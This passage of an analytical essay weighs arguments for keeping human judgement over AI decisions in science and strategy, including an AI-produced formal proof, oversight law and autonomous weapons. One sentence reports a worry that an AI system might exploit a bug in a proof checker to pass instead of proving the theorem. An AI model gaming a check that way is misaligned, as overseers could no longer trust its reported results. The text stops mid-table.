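The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of the argument about harms in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The first four steps below are Rudner's, and the last two extend them to AI.

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
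2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, someone must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.
5. People should make such value judgements.
6. Therefore people should decide which hypotheses to accept.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We rightly demand more evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. If a hypothesis has probability p of being true, wrongly accepting it does harm A and wrongly rejecting it does harm R, then accepting it does less expected harm than rejecting it when p is above A/(A + R).

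Suppose the laboratory is 90% sure that a compound is safe. If giving patients an unsafe compound is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, the threshold for giving it to patients is 99%, so 90% is not enough. If the laboratory is only deciding whether to study the compound for another week, and abandoning a good compound is nine times as bad as wasting a week, the threshold is 10%.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956). He argued that scientists should only report probabilities and leave others to act on them. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, so no single threshold could suit them all. The laboratory would report 90%, and the hospital and the laboratory's manager would each apply their own threshold. This approach would suit AI systems, which can put a probability on each of the 1,000 hypotheses, though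 somebody would have to check that the probabilities were reliable.

Rudner had expected this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. This is not very convincing, since people can be fairly sure of something without accepting any claim about how confident they are. Heather Douglas gave a better answer in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). Scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report, and mistakes in those choices also do harm.

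One of Douglas's examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists judged which slides of the rats' livers showed tumours. Experts evaluated the same slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and got different counts. Suppose 10 slides out of 50 clearly show tumours and 6 are borderline. The tumour rate is 32% if the pathologist counts the borderline slides and 20% if not. Counting them risks needlessly strict regulation, and leaving them out risks harm to people's health.

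A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologist to give a probability for each slide. That would help, but somebody would still have to choose a statistical model, which rats to exclude and when to stop checking. Scientists can't attach a probability to every such choice without making further choices, so Douglas seems right that they can't leave all the value judgements to others.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because people can make a value judgement once and apply it to many cases. The laboratory's staff could decide how bad a missed discovery is compared with a wasted week, and an AI system could apply that ratio to all 1,000 hypotheses. The system would probably apply the ratio more consistently than people would, given how much the Duke researchers' ratings varied.

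The staff don't need to agree on an exact ratio. If they think a missed discovery is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a wasted week, any hypothesis with a probability above about 17% is worth a week's work, and any below about 5% isn't. Only those in between need a person's decision. Standards set in advance won't cover everything, since an AI system that analyses data makes many small choices that nobody foresaw. The staff could identify and review the choices that would change the conclusion if made differently. Inductive risk is therefore a good reason for people to set the standards and review borderline cases, but not to pick every hypothesis.

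### Results without understanding

In "Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research" (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand something more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. And they may believe that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects the views of its makers and those in its training data.

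Someone who wants people to keep choosing could use this work as follows:

1. Science aims at understanding as well as correct results.
2. AI systems can produce correct results that nobody understands.
3. People who rely on these systems overestimate their own understanding, so they don't notice what is missing.
4. Therefore people should keep making scientific judgements themselves.

Messeri and Crockett base their warning on earlier research, not on a new experiment with scientists. The study by Recchia and colleagues gives some support to the third premise, since its participants became more confident in AI answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. A mathematical proof from November 2026 is a harder test, because it is correct and no person has read all of it.

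### How a computer certified the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It holds that all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some "trivial" ones that mathematicians already understood. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

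On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. By his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting and steered the search towards a similar situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line a minute and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 140 years to read it.

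Human mathematicians skip steps that their readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each one follows from the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean sends each proof to a small program called the kernel, which confirms that every step obeys the rules. This check doesn't require finding the proof or understanding why it works, just as anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without knowing how to find those factors. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to trust Claude to accept a proof that Claude wrote.

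Lean's kernel might have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered a number of them in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner had not seen any system try this unless asked to.

Using several independent checkers reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. One of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under Breitner's supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes that con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the compiler that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate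 the checker into another programming language, which uses a different compiler.

This is slightly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have had to pass checkers that other people wrote independently.

By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof could also assume what it is supposed to prove. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a check of all 175,187 files found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

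### What people still had to read

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but not that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

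People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone limited the Riemann hypothesis to the first million zeros, which mathematicians checked long ago, a proof could pass every checker and establish nothing new.

People have about twenty lines to read for the Riemann hypothesis, including some for related theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. One clause excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the Lean version assigns an arbitrary value at 1. The definition comes from *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll. Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked the clause, and two other mathematicians noticed the problem. If the arbitrary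 value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a trivial reason. Somebody had to check the value, which is about −0.977, to establish that the omission would have done no harm.

Other statements take much more reading. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library, according to the Xena blog. An AI system has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

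Mathematicians could therefore read about twenty lines instead of 17 million without making the result less reliable. The laboratory can't do the same, because no program can confirm that a hypothesis about bacteria is true. But its staff will also have to make sure that the goal they give an AI system expresses what they mean.

### Certified but not understood

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It has withheld the money for Anthropic's proof because its rules also require mathematicians to understand and broadly accept a proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Alpöge released no readable paper with the code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge put the written version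 at about 60,000 pages, after first saying as a joke that it was more than 250,000.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By this definition, the Lean code isn't yet a proof. The mathematician Artan Sheshmani disagrees in *167年难题迎来形式化验证 人类能否真正读懂它* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, and says that a correctly verified formal proof is valid. The dispute is partly about what the word "proof" means, as Sheshmani also wants an explanation that mathematicians can teach, question and build on. People can use a theorem once they know it is true, Sheshmani says, and understanding why it is true also lets them try the same method on other problems.

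The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is already very useful because mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis's consequences. Hundreds of papers and books explore them, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Mathematicians had also expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields, but Williams thought it was too early to say whether this one contains ideas that they can use elsewhere.

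The case supports the first two premises but not the third. Mathematicians had no illusion of understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody could mistake 17 million lines of code for an explanation. An illusion is more likely when a result comes with fluent prose, like the explanations that persuaded medical students to accept wrong advice. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide could have created this illusion, but Rubinstein states in it that it depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

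People may also come to understand the proof in time. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in about eight months at a line a minute. In October, AI had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts managed to understand that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

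Mathematicians may not have time to do this for every proof. Thang Luong, who led work on an AI system for mathematics at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A team that needed three months to digest each of the 722 manuscripts from OpenAI's model would take 180 years to finish. Luong wants automatic verification to become standard. That would establish whether proofs are correct, but people would still have to work to understand them.

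Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine a world where machines make the discoveries and mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. Neither idea requires people to choose which proof an AI system should attempt at each step, so the argument from understanding mostly supports human work after a discovery. People will also have to choose which discoveries to study, since they can't study them all.

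Understanding is more useful for the laboratory's next choice than this suggests. A theorem has no exceptions, so mathematicians can use it safely without knowing why it is true. But a treatment that kills one strain of bacteria may fail against another, and someone who knows how it works is more likely to predict when. The laboratory might therefore prefer a hypothesis with a clear mechanism over one with slightly better odds. The staff could write that preference into the selection criteria, along with their judgement of how bad different errors are.

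### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words, and called this tacit knowledge. "The TEA Set" (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, gives an example from laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded by following published descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one.

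1. Judging whether an experiment is worth running takes practical know-how that experimenters haven't written down.
2. AI systems learn mainly from written material.
3. They therefore lack this know-how.
4. Therefore people should choose the experiments.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* agrees that people are still ahead in tacit experimental understanding and in telling important questions from merely easy ones. Google DeepMind likewise says that AI models lack the craft that lets a scientist coax cells into growing.

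But know-how can be unwritten for different reasons. A technician may know that one strain grows badly on plates more than a week old, but may never have had a reason to write it down. Scientists can now record this kind of knowledge in "skills", which are often just text files of instructions for an AI agent. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at Google DeepMind, has turned parts of her own research process into skills. This won't work as well for things the technician can't put into words, such as how a healthy culture looks. An AI system might learn some of those from images and results, if the laboratory keeps them.

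Engineers can also design the work so that it needs less craft. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran the experiments itself. Adam worked in a narrow area with standardised procedures, so it doesn't show that robots can do without tacit knowledge in general.

Even when only people have the know-how, they can contribute it without making the final choice. Suppose an AI system gives hypothesis 412 a 60% chance of being right and hypothesis 87 a 50% chance. A technician knows that in this laboratory the test for 412 works only one time in three, while the test for 87 works nine times in ten. The chance of confirming the hypothesis is then 20% for 412 and 45% for 87, so the laboratory should test 87 if the two are equally important. The technician's two estimates are enough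 to reverse the choice. Nobody could make such estimates for 1,000 hypotheses, but a technician could for a shortlist of 50.

This arrangement depends on someone still doing bench work. If robots took over all of it, the technician's knowledge would go out of date, much as other experts may lose skills they no longer practise.

### When every laboratory asks the same model

The arguments so far are about one laboratory, but a choice that is sensible for each laboratory can be bad for science as a whole if every laboratory makes it.

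1. Nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so science does better when laboratories try different ones.
2. Laboratories that use the same AI model to rank ideas will tend to pick the same approach.
3. People who choose separately will pick more varied approaches.
4. Therefore people should choose.

Suppose ten laboratories work on one problem, and only one of ten possible approaches will succeed. A model identifies the right approach 30% of the time and a human expert 15% of the time, but the experts' choices may be independent of each other.

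| How the ten laboratories choose | Chance that at least one picks the right approach |
|---|---|
| All take the model's top choice | 30% |
| Ten experts choose independently | 80% |
| The experts think alike and act as three independent groups | 39% |
| The experts think alike and act as two independent groups | 28% |

A community of experts who are each half as accurate as the model can do much better than the model, but only if they really disagree. If they act as two groups, science would do slightly better by following the model.

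There is some evidence that AI makes choices more alike. Youngblood and colleagues point out that when many people use one model both to propose and to rank ideas, their selections become correlated. In one study they describe, people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. The ideas of people who worked without AI were all unique, but 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, AI models searching by themselves settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds, while people explored more widely.

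The second premise is plausible but untested for laboratories ranking hypotheses, which neither experiment involved. The toy study was about coming up with ideas, and a community could have similar ideas but still rank them differently.

The third premise is also doubtful, because people converge even without AI. Youngblood and colleagues report that the variety of opening moves in Go peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AI could beat the best players. On Artbreeder, a website where people remix each other's images, users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images. The engineering panels that Criscuolo and colleagues studied gave less support to the most novel projects. Scientists in one field often have the same training and read the same journals, so ten of them may be closer to two or three groups than to ten independent judges.

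Science could also get variety without giving people the final choice. In the example, a funder could assign each laboratory a different approach from the model's ranking, which would guarantee that one laboratory tried the right approach. Laboratories could also use different models, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Youngblood and colleagues describe story-writing experiments in which mixed networks of people and AI systems became more diverse over time than networks of AI alone, so including some people among the judges probably helps.

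Those people would have to judge before they see the model's ranking. Ten laboratory heads who read the same recommendation and mostly follow it would add little variety, even though a human made the final choice in every laboratory.

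## Arguments for human judgement in strategic decisions

If one hypothesis fails its test, a laboratory can try another, but its funder may have only one chance to decide whether to close the whole antibiotic programme and spend the money on vaccines. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes strategic decisions as uncertain and often irreversible. They are also rare, mistakes in them do serious damage, and they often involve opponents who adapt. A company may cut its prices when a rival enters its market, and an army may hide its tanks when it learns that a satellite can see them. People may also disagree about the aim. Shareholders and employees can want different things from a merger, and citizens can disagree about which aims justify a war.

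People who make strategic decisions get poor feedback on them. Suppose an executive buys one company a year for ten years, and each purchase clearly succeeds or fails. An executive with a 60% chance of success on each purchase has a 63% chance of at least six successes. One with a 50% chance on each purchase still has a 38% chance of at least six, so ten years of results barely distinguish the two. Real records are even less informative, because results take years to arrive and nobody sees what would have happened without the purchase. Strategic decisions therefore rarely meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

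The main arguments for human judgement in strategy are about who decides what matters and who answers for the result. Poor feedback on strategic decisions isn't a reason to prefer people, because an AI system has the same few results to learn from.

### Prediction and judgement as complements

*Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper printers increase demand for ink. The book argues that cheaper prediction raises the value of judgement in the same way. It uses "judgement" narrowly, to mean deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

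*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies the argument to war. According to an article from Georgia Tech, it divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, but someone still has to relate the prediction to goals and values.

Suppose a government faces a 1% chance of attack by a neighbour in an ordinary month. Mobilising the army costs 1 unit. If the attack comes, mobilising prevents harm worth either 5 or 50 units, depending on how ministers weigh lives and territory against money. They should mobilise when the expected harm prevented is more than 1 unit.

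| Chance of attack | Expected harm prevented if ministers value it at 5 | If they value it at 50 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | Wait in both cases |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | Depends on the value |
| 90% | 4.5 | 45 | Mobilise in both cases |

Without a forecast, ministers should wait under either valuation, so they don't need to decide which is right. A modest forecasting system might flag one month in ten and put the chance of attack in those months at 10%. Ministers should then mobilise under one valuation and wait under the other, so the forecast has made their judgement necessary. If a much better system put the chance of attack at 90% when it gave a warning, they would no longer need to choose between the valuations, because they should mobilise under both.

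For any single question, then, better predictions make human judgement more valuable only up to a point. But better predictions also raise new questions. For example, a government that knew an attack was three weeks away could strike first, and would have to weigh its own soldiers' lives against deaths in the neighbouring country.

Valuable judgement may also be scarce. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that war may not provide the good data and clear judgement that AI needs. In their abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they add that both will become attractive targets. If the neighbour learns that ministers mobilise at 10%, it can keep its visible preparations just below that level, or stage false alarms until they raise the threshold. Goldfarb and Lindsay had already described human judgement as both an organisational strength and a strategic liability in *Artificial Intelligence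 in War* (2020).

Like the argument from inductive risk, the complements argument supports letting people set the values, but not necessarily letting them make every choice. Fixing values in advance saves work for a laboratory with 1,000 hypotheses, but it would save little for a government that faces an invasion once in a generation, which would also have to guess at circumstances it can't foresee. Deciding what matters is therefore harder to separate from the final choice when decisions are rare, so the complements argument is stronger for strategy than for science.

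### Whether AI can learn judgement from past choices

The argument would be much weaker if AI could learn judgement too, and to some extent it can. Suppose ministers mobilised after past warnings of a 12% and a 15% risk, but not after warnings of 4% and 6%. They acted as if mobilising would prevent harm worth about 8 to 17 times its cost if the threat proved real. An AI system could use this range to predict that they would mobilise after a warning of 20%.

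The system would also need information about what ministers believed at the time. If they privately thought the real risk was 30%, not the 12% they were warned of, their choice shows only that they valued the harm at more than about 3. Past choices reflect both beliefs and values, and separating the two requires evidence from many choices or from other sources.

Governments make few decisions about invasions, and evidence from other decisions may not transfer. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* reports that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb place AI's "sweet spot" in situations with rich data. The review warns against applying data about people driving Teslas to soldiers driving tanks. Similarly, a government's past spending on flood defences may be a poor guide to what it would risk in a war.

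Values also change, so after an election the record of past decisions shows what the previous government wanted. An AI system that imitates past decisions will also imitate past mistakes, including those that ministers came to regret.

Past strategic choices alone are usually too few to teach an AI system judgement, but it could also learn from ministers' responses to hundreds of invented crises, and language models already learn a good deal from text about what people value. The claim that AI can't learn judgement is therefore too strong. Even if a system always predicted ministers' decisions correctly, though, that wouldn't give it the authority to make them.

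### AI as a judge of business strategy

Researchers have tested how well AI evaluates business strategies mostly by comparing its evaluations with those of experts. Doshi and colleagues ran two studies, one with 60 business models generated by AI and the other with 60 that people had submitted to a competition. They had several language models rank the business models, varying the prompts and assigned roles, and compared the rankings with those of human experts.

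Doshi and colleagues found that AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but that rankings based on many evaluations tended to resemble experts' rankings. Combining evaluations helps because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose one AI evaluation has a correlation of 0.3 with the experts' view, and any two AI evaluations have a correlation of 0.25 with each other. The average of ten evaluations would have a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' view. Adding more evaluations could not raise the correlation above 0.6, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the evaluations share. A manager who asks a chatbot once which of two strategies is better should therefore give the answer little weight.

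*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared AI with entrepreneurs and investors. The researchers had GPT assess each business plan three times, using prompts that mirrored the human judges' instructions. According to McCombs School of Business' *Need a Business Plan?*, GPT's evaluations correlated more strongly with the investors' average scores than the investors' scores did with one another.

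This is less impressive than it sounds, because an average is less noisy than a single score. Suppose any two investors' scores have a correlation of 0.3. One investor's scores would then have a correlation of 0.45 with the average of five other investors, and the average of three more investors would have a correlation of 0.62 with it. GPT could therefore produce the reported result without being any better than an ordinary investor, though it would still be much cheaper.

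Ketkar also says that AI was better at predicting which plan would succeed. That would be stronger evidence than agreement with investors. But a start-up's success depends heavily on luck and on its founders' later decisions, so showing a reliable difference would require a large number of start-ups.

A simulation can supply the outcomes that expert rankings lack. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 21 proprietary and 13 open-source models on Back Bay Battery, a business exercise. Players have to balance short-term profit against investment in emerging technologies. They can't reverse their decisions, and the results arrive late. The exercise therefore resembles real strategy more than ranking plans does, but it has fixed rules and a known aim. Because it is widely used, the models' training data may also have included advice on how to play it.

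Even accurate AI advice may give a company no advantage if its rivals have the same advice. Suppose two companies bid for a start-up, and both use the same AI estimate that the start-up is worth 100. Both will bid nearly 100, and the winner will gain almost nothing. To profit, a bidder needs some private advantage, such as a factory that could use the start-up's technology. Managers who know of such an advantage can contribute information that a shared model lacks, at least until they enter it into their own AI system.

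### Control, legitimacy and blame

Some arguments for human control would survive even if AI became better at strategy than people. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave an influential account of such control in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), a title that uses a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
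- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A system that mobilises the army automatically fails the tracking condition if it treats foreign troops who have come to help after an earthquake as an invasion force, because ministers would see the troops' purpose as a reason not to mobilise. A system that recommends mobilisation fails the tracing condition if ministers approve every recommendation without understanding the system and nobody else involved understands it either. A human can therefore be in the loop without having meaningful control. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so people could also have meaningful control over a system that acts without their approval.

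John Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) argues that a government's decisions legitimately bind people only if people can take part in making them and can understand how officials reach them. Algorithms increasingly shape these decisions in ways that few people can follow or influence. Relying on algorithms could therefore make government less legitimate even if it led to better decisions.

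Someone who judges a procedure only by its results would reject Danaher's starting point. Others might reply that citizens already accept decisions they can't follow, such as a central bank's choice of interest rate. A parliament can still question the bank's governors and change its mandate, however. An AI system that set interest rates could be legitimate on similar terms if somebody could explain its decisions well enough for a parliament to challenge them. Danaher's argument is weaker for a private company, whose owners can delegate its strategy without depriving citizens of a say in public decisions.

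Requiring human oversight may achieve very little. Ben Green's "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because of automation bias. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable without correcting its faults. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with both open to public review.

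A benefits office could test how well its oversight works by planting errors among thousands of claims and counting how many its staff catch. A defence ministry can rehearse a crisis, but it won't see enough real ones to learn how well its oversight works. However, ministers may have weeks to consider a single strategic decision, while a clerk who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. Ministers can therefore exercise real oversight more easily than the clerk can, as long as they look beyond the options an AI system has selected for them.

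Nominal oversight can also put the blame on the wrong person. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

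Both objections apply when a decision-maker has responsibility without control, but not when they have the time and information to question a recommendation and can reject it without being punished for the delay.

### The argument from speed

Human deliberation takes time, so a rival that skips it can act sooner. On this argument, companies and armies that keep people in their decisions will lose to those that don't. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior US defence leaders have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

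The United States is already trying to use military AI faster. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported a presidential order to do so in June. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described plans for a new command, which the defence secretary had proposed only two months earlier.

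By Amdahl's law, the advantage of removing people from a decision depends on how much of the total time they take. Suppose a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds. If a sailor needs 15 seconds to approve a defensive shot and the shot needs 10 seconds to reach the missile, the shot arrives five seconds too late. But if a merger takes 26 weeks and the directors deliberate for two of them, removing the directors saves only about 8% of the time. Most strategic decisions are more like the merger. For threats like the missile, commanders can authorise automatic defence in advance for set conditions and keep the power to switch it off.

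Even where speed helps each side, both may lose by pursuing it. Suppose two rival powers each gain 3 if both keep people in their decisions. If only one removes them, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both remove them, each gains 2. Whatever its rival does, each power gains more by removing people, but both end up worse off than if both had kept them. A treaty could help, though an inspector would find it hard to tell whether a person or a computer had approved an attack.

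These figures leave out accidents. If removing people increases the expected loss from accidents by more than 1, each power does better by keeping them. The increase could easily be that large for a decision to go to war, because a system that misclassified a military exercise as an attack could start a war within minutes. But some of the harm from accidents falls on other countries, so a government that counts only its own losses may still remove people.

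Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will make war as fast as the argument assumes. They expect AI-enabled conflict to involve uncertainty, organisational friction and persistent controversy, because people will still have to work out what the predictions mean for their aims.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. On this view, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this with switching to self-driving cars once they prove safer than human drivers.

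The comparison with cars works poorly for strategy. Cars make millions of similar journeys, almost everyone wants to arrive safely, and crash rates are a reasonable measure of who drives better. Nobody has comparable figures for wars or mergers, and people disagree about what counts as a good result.

Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for people to keep control of the future.

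Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He compared government by AI with autocracy, and said that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more automation of such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases".

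Axios, which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. The companies all sell systems that automate decisions, so their leaders have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Anthropic had also listed its shares only the week before. Amodei and Altman have stated quite similar positions on who should govern.

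Amodei's distinction is useful because it separates accuracy from aims. If patients and doctors agree on what a cancer drug should do, an AI system can design it without deciding how anyone should live. The distinction is harder to apply to larger tasks. Suppose a parliament asks an AI system to draft the national budget and passes the draft unread every year. The system was asked only to complete a task, but in practice it decides how the country spends its money. To keep drafting separate from deciding, members of parliament would have to understand the draft well enough to demand a different one.

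The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". They could lose control this way without anyone choosing to hand it over.

### What current rules require

European Union law will require human oversight of some AI systems, but it generally doesn't require a person to make the final choice. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. The rule is stricter for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

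These requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The list doesn't include business strategy, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog explains. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 14's focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of automation bias, the design of a system and the context in which people use it.

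US weapons policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) governs the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons, which must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense and other reporters. The directive bans no particular weapon, but senior officials must review any autonomous weapon that isn't exempt before the military develops and deploys it.

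International rules on autonomous weapons are still at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on them. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. A coalition campaigning for a ban counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

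The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. If the experts adopt this phrase, they will have to decide whether it requires a person to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control would not require such approval.

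## Ways to spend limited human attention

Current law and the main arguments for human control rarely require a person to approve every AI decision, so an organisation can usually choose which decisions its people look at. The laboratory's staff have about 1,000 minutes for 1,000 hypotheses. They could spend that time in several ways, each of which leaves something unread.

| Design | What it saves | What it risks |
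|---|---|---|
| People review only items where an error is likely and costly | Reviews of safe or trivial items | Errors in items that wrongly looked safe |
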